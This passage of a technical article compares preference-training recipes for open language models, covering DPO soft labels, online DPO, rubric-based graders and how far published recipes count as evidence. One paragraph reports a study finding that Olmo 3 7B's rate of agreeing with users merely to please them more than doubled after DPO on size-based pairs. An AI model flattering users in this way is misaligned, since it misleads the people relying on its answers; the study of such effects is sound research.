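where m is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. The loss is lowest when σ(m) equals p, so a probability of 0.73 sets a target margin of 1. The soft labels therefore address the problem of false certainty that Azar and colleagues raised, provided that the reward model's probabilities are accurate. Mistral adjusts the reward model to calibrate them.

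Mistral also makes any response that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically lose the comparison, which corrects a fault that a fixed dataset might never contain. The developers report that online DPO aligned the model with human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO, which agrees with the controlled experiments on fresh responses.

Olmo 3 did not test DPO as the final stage, so its results do not show whether preference training should come before or after reinforcement learning. Its larger models' chat scores fell during reinforcement learning, which is a reason to try DPO last. Mistral describes its own final stage as a way to polish the reasoning models' conversation and instruction following.

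### Graders and rubrics in place of human comparisons

For requests whose answers a program can't check, Olmo 3 uses Qwen3 32B to score each response from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparison with a reference answer. Mistral generates a rubric, a list of specific requirements, for each prompt, and a language model judges which requirements the response meets. The reward is the fraction met.

Such scores rank or tie every pair of responses, including pairs that are incomparable. Two responses that meet different halves of a rubric receive the same reward. POLPO avoids this loss of information by keeping each test separate. For instructions with several constraints, Olmo 3 gives a reward of 1 only if the response satisfies all of them, so a response that misses one of five constraints is treated the same as one that misses all five.

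Human judgement still affects the choice of model. Olmo 3's developers compared candidate checkpoints using both benchmark scores and "vibe tests", in which they read each checkpoint's responses. They started reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but whose responses read better.

### How far a recipe counts as evidence

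A published recipe shows what one team found good enough within its budget. Ettinger and colleagues lacked the resources to test every combination of data and algorithm for reinforcement learning, and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mixture for the larger model. Lambert argues that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. The Olmo 3 experiments on preference pairs cannot test this, because they vary the data and keep the loss fixed. Lambert is also one of Olmo 3's core contributors, so his view and the recipe are not independent evidence.

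Results from outside the team are less favourable to size-based pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested them on two small instruction-tuned models. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised the average over seven benchmarks by only 0.2 points for Qwen2 1.5B and 0.3 for Gemma 2 2B, while a preference mixture made for OLMo 2 raised it by 3.2 and 3.8 points. In Olmo 3's own comparison, the size-based pairs had done better than OLMo 2's data. The conflict may be due to the different starting models, but other developers cannot assume the recipe will work for them.

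The pairs can also teach a model unintended behaviour, including behaviour that *Olmo 3*'s benchmarks for maths, coding, knowledge, chat and safety don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agrees with users for the sake of agreeing. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the 125,000 size-based pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the 125,000 judged pairs alone, likely because a label based on model size rewards every difference between the large model and the small one, whether or not it makes the response better.

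Public recipes may also be unrepresentative. The chosen responses for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 came from another developer's stronger model, but a company that already has the strongest model has no such source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the preference stage of their leading models, so the popularity of DPO in open recipes is weak evidence about what those companies use.
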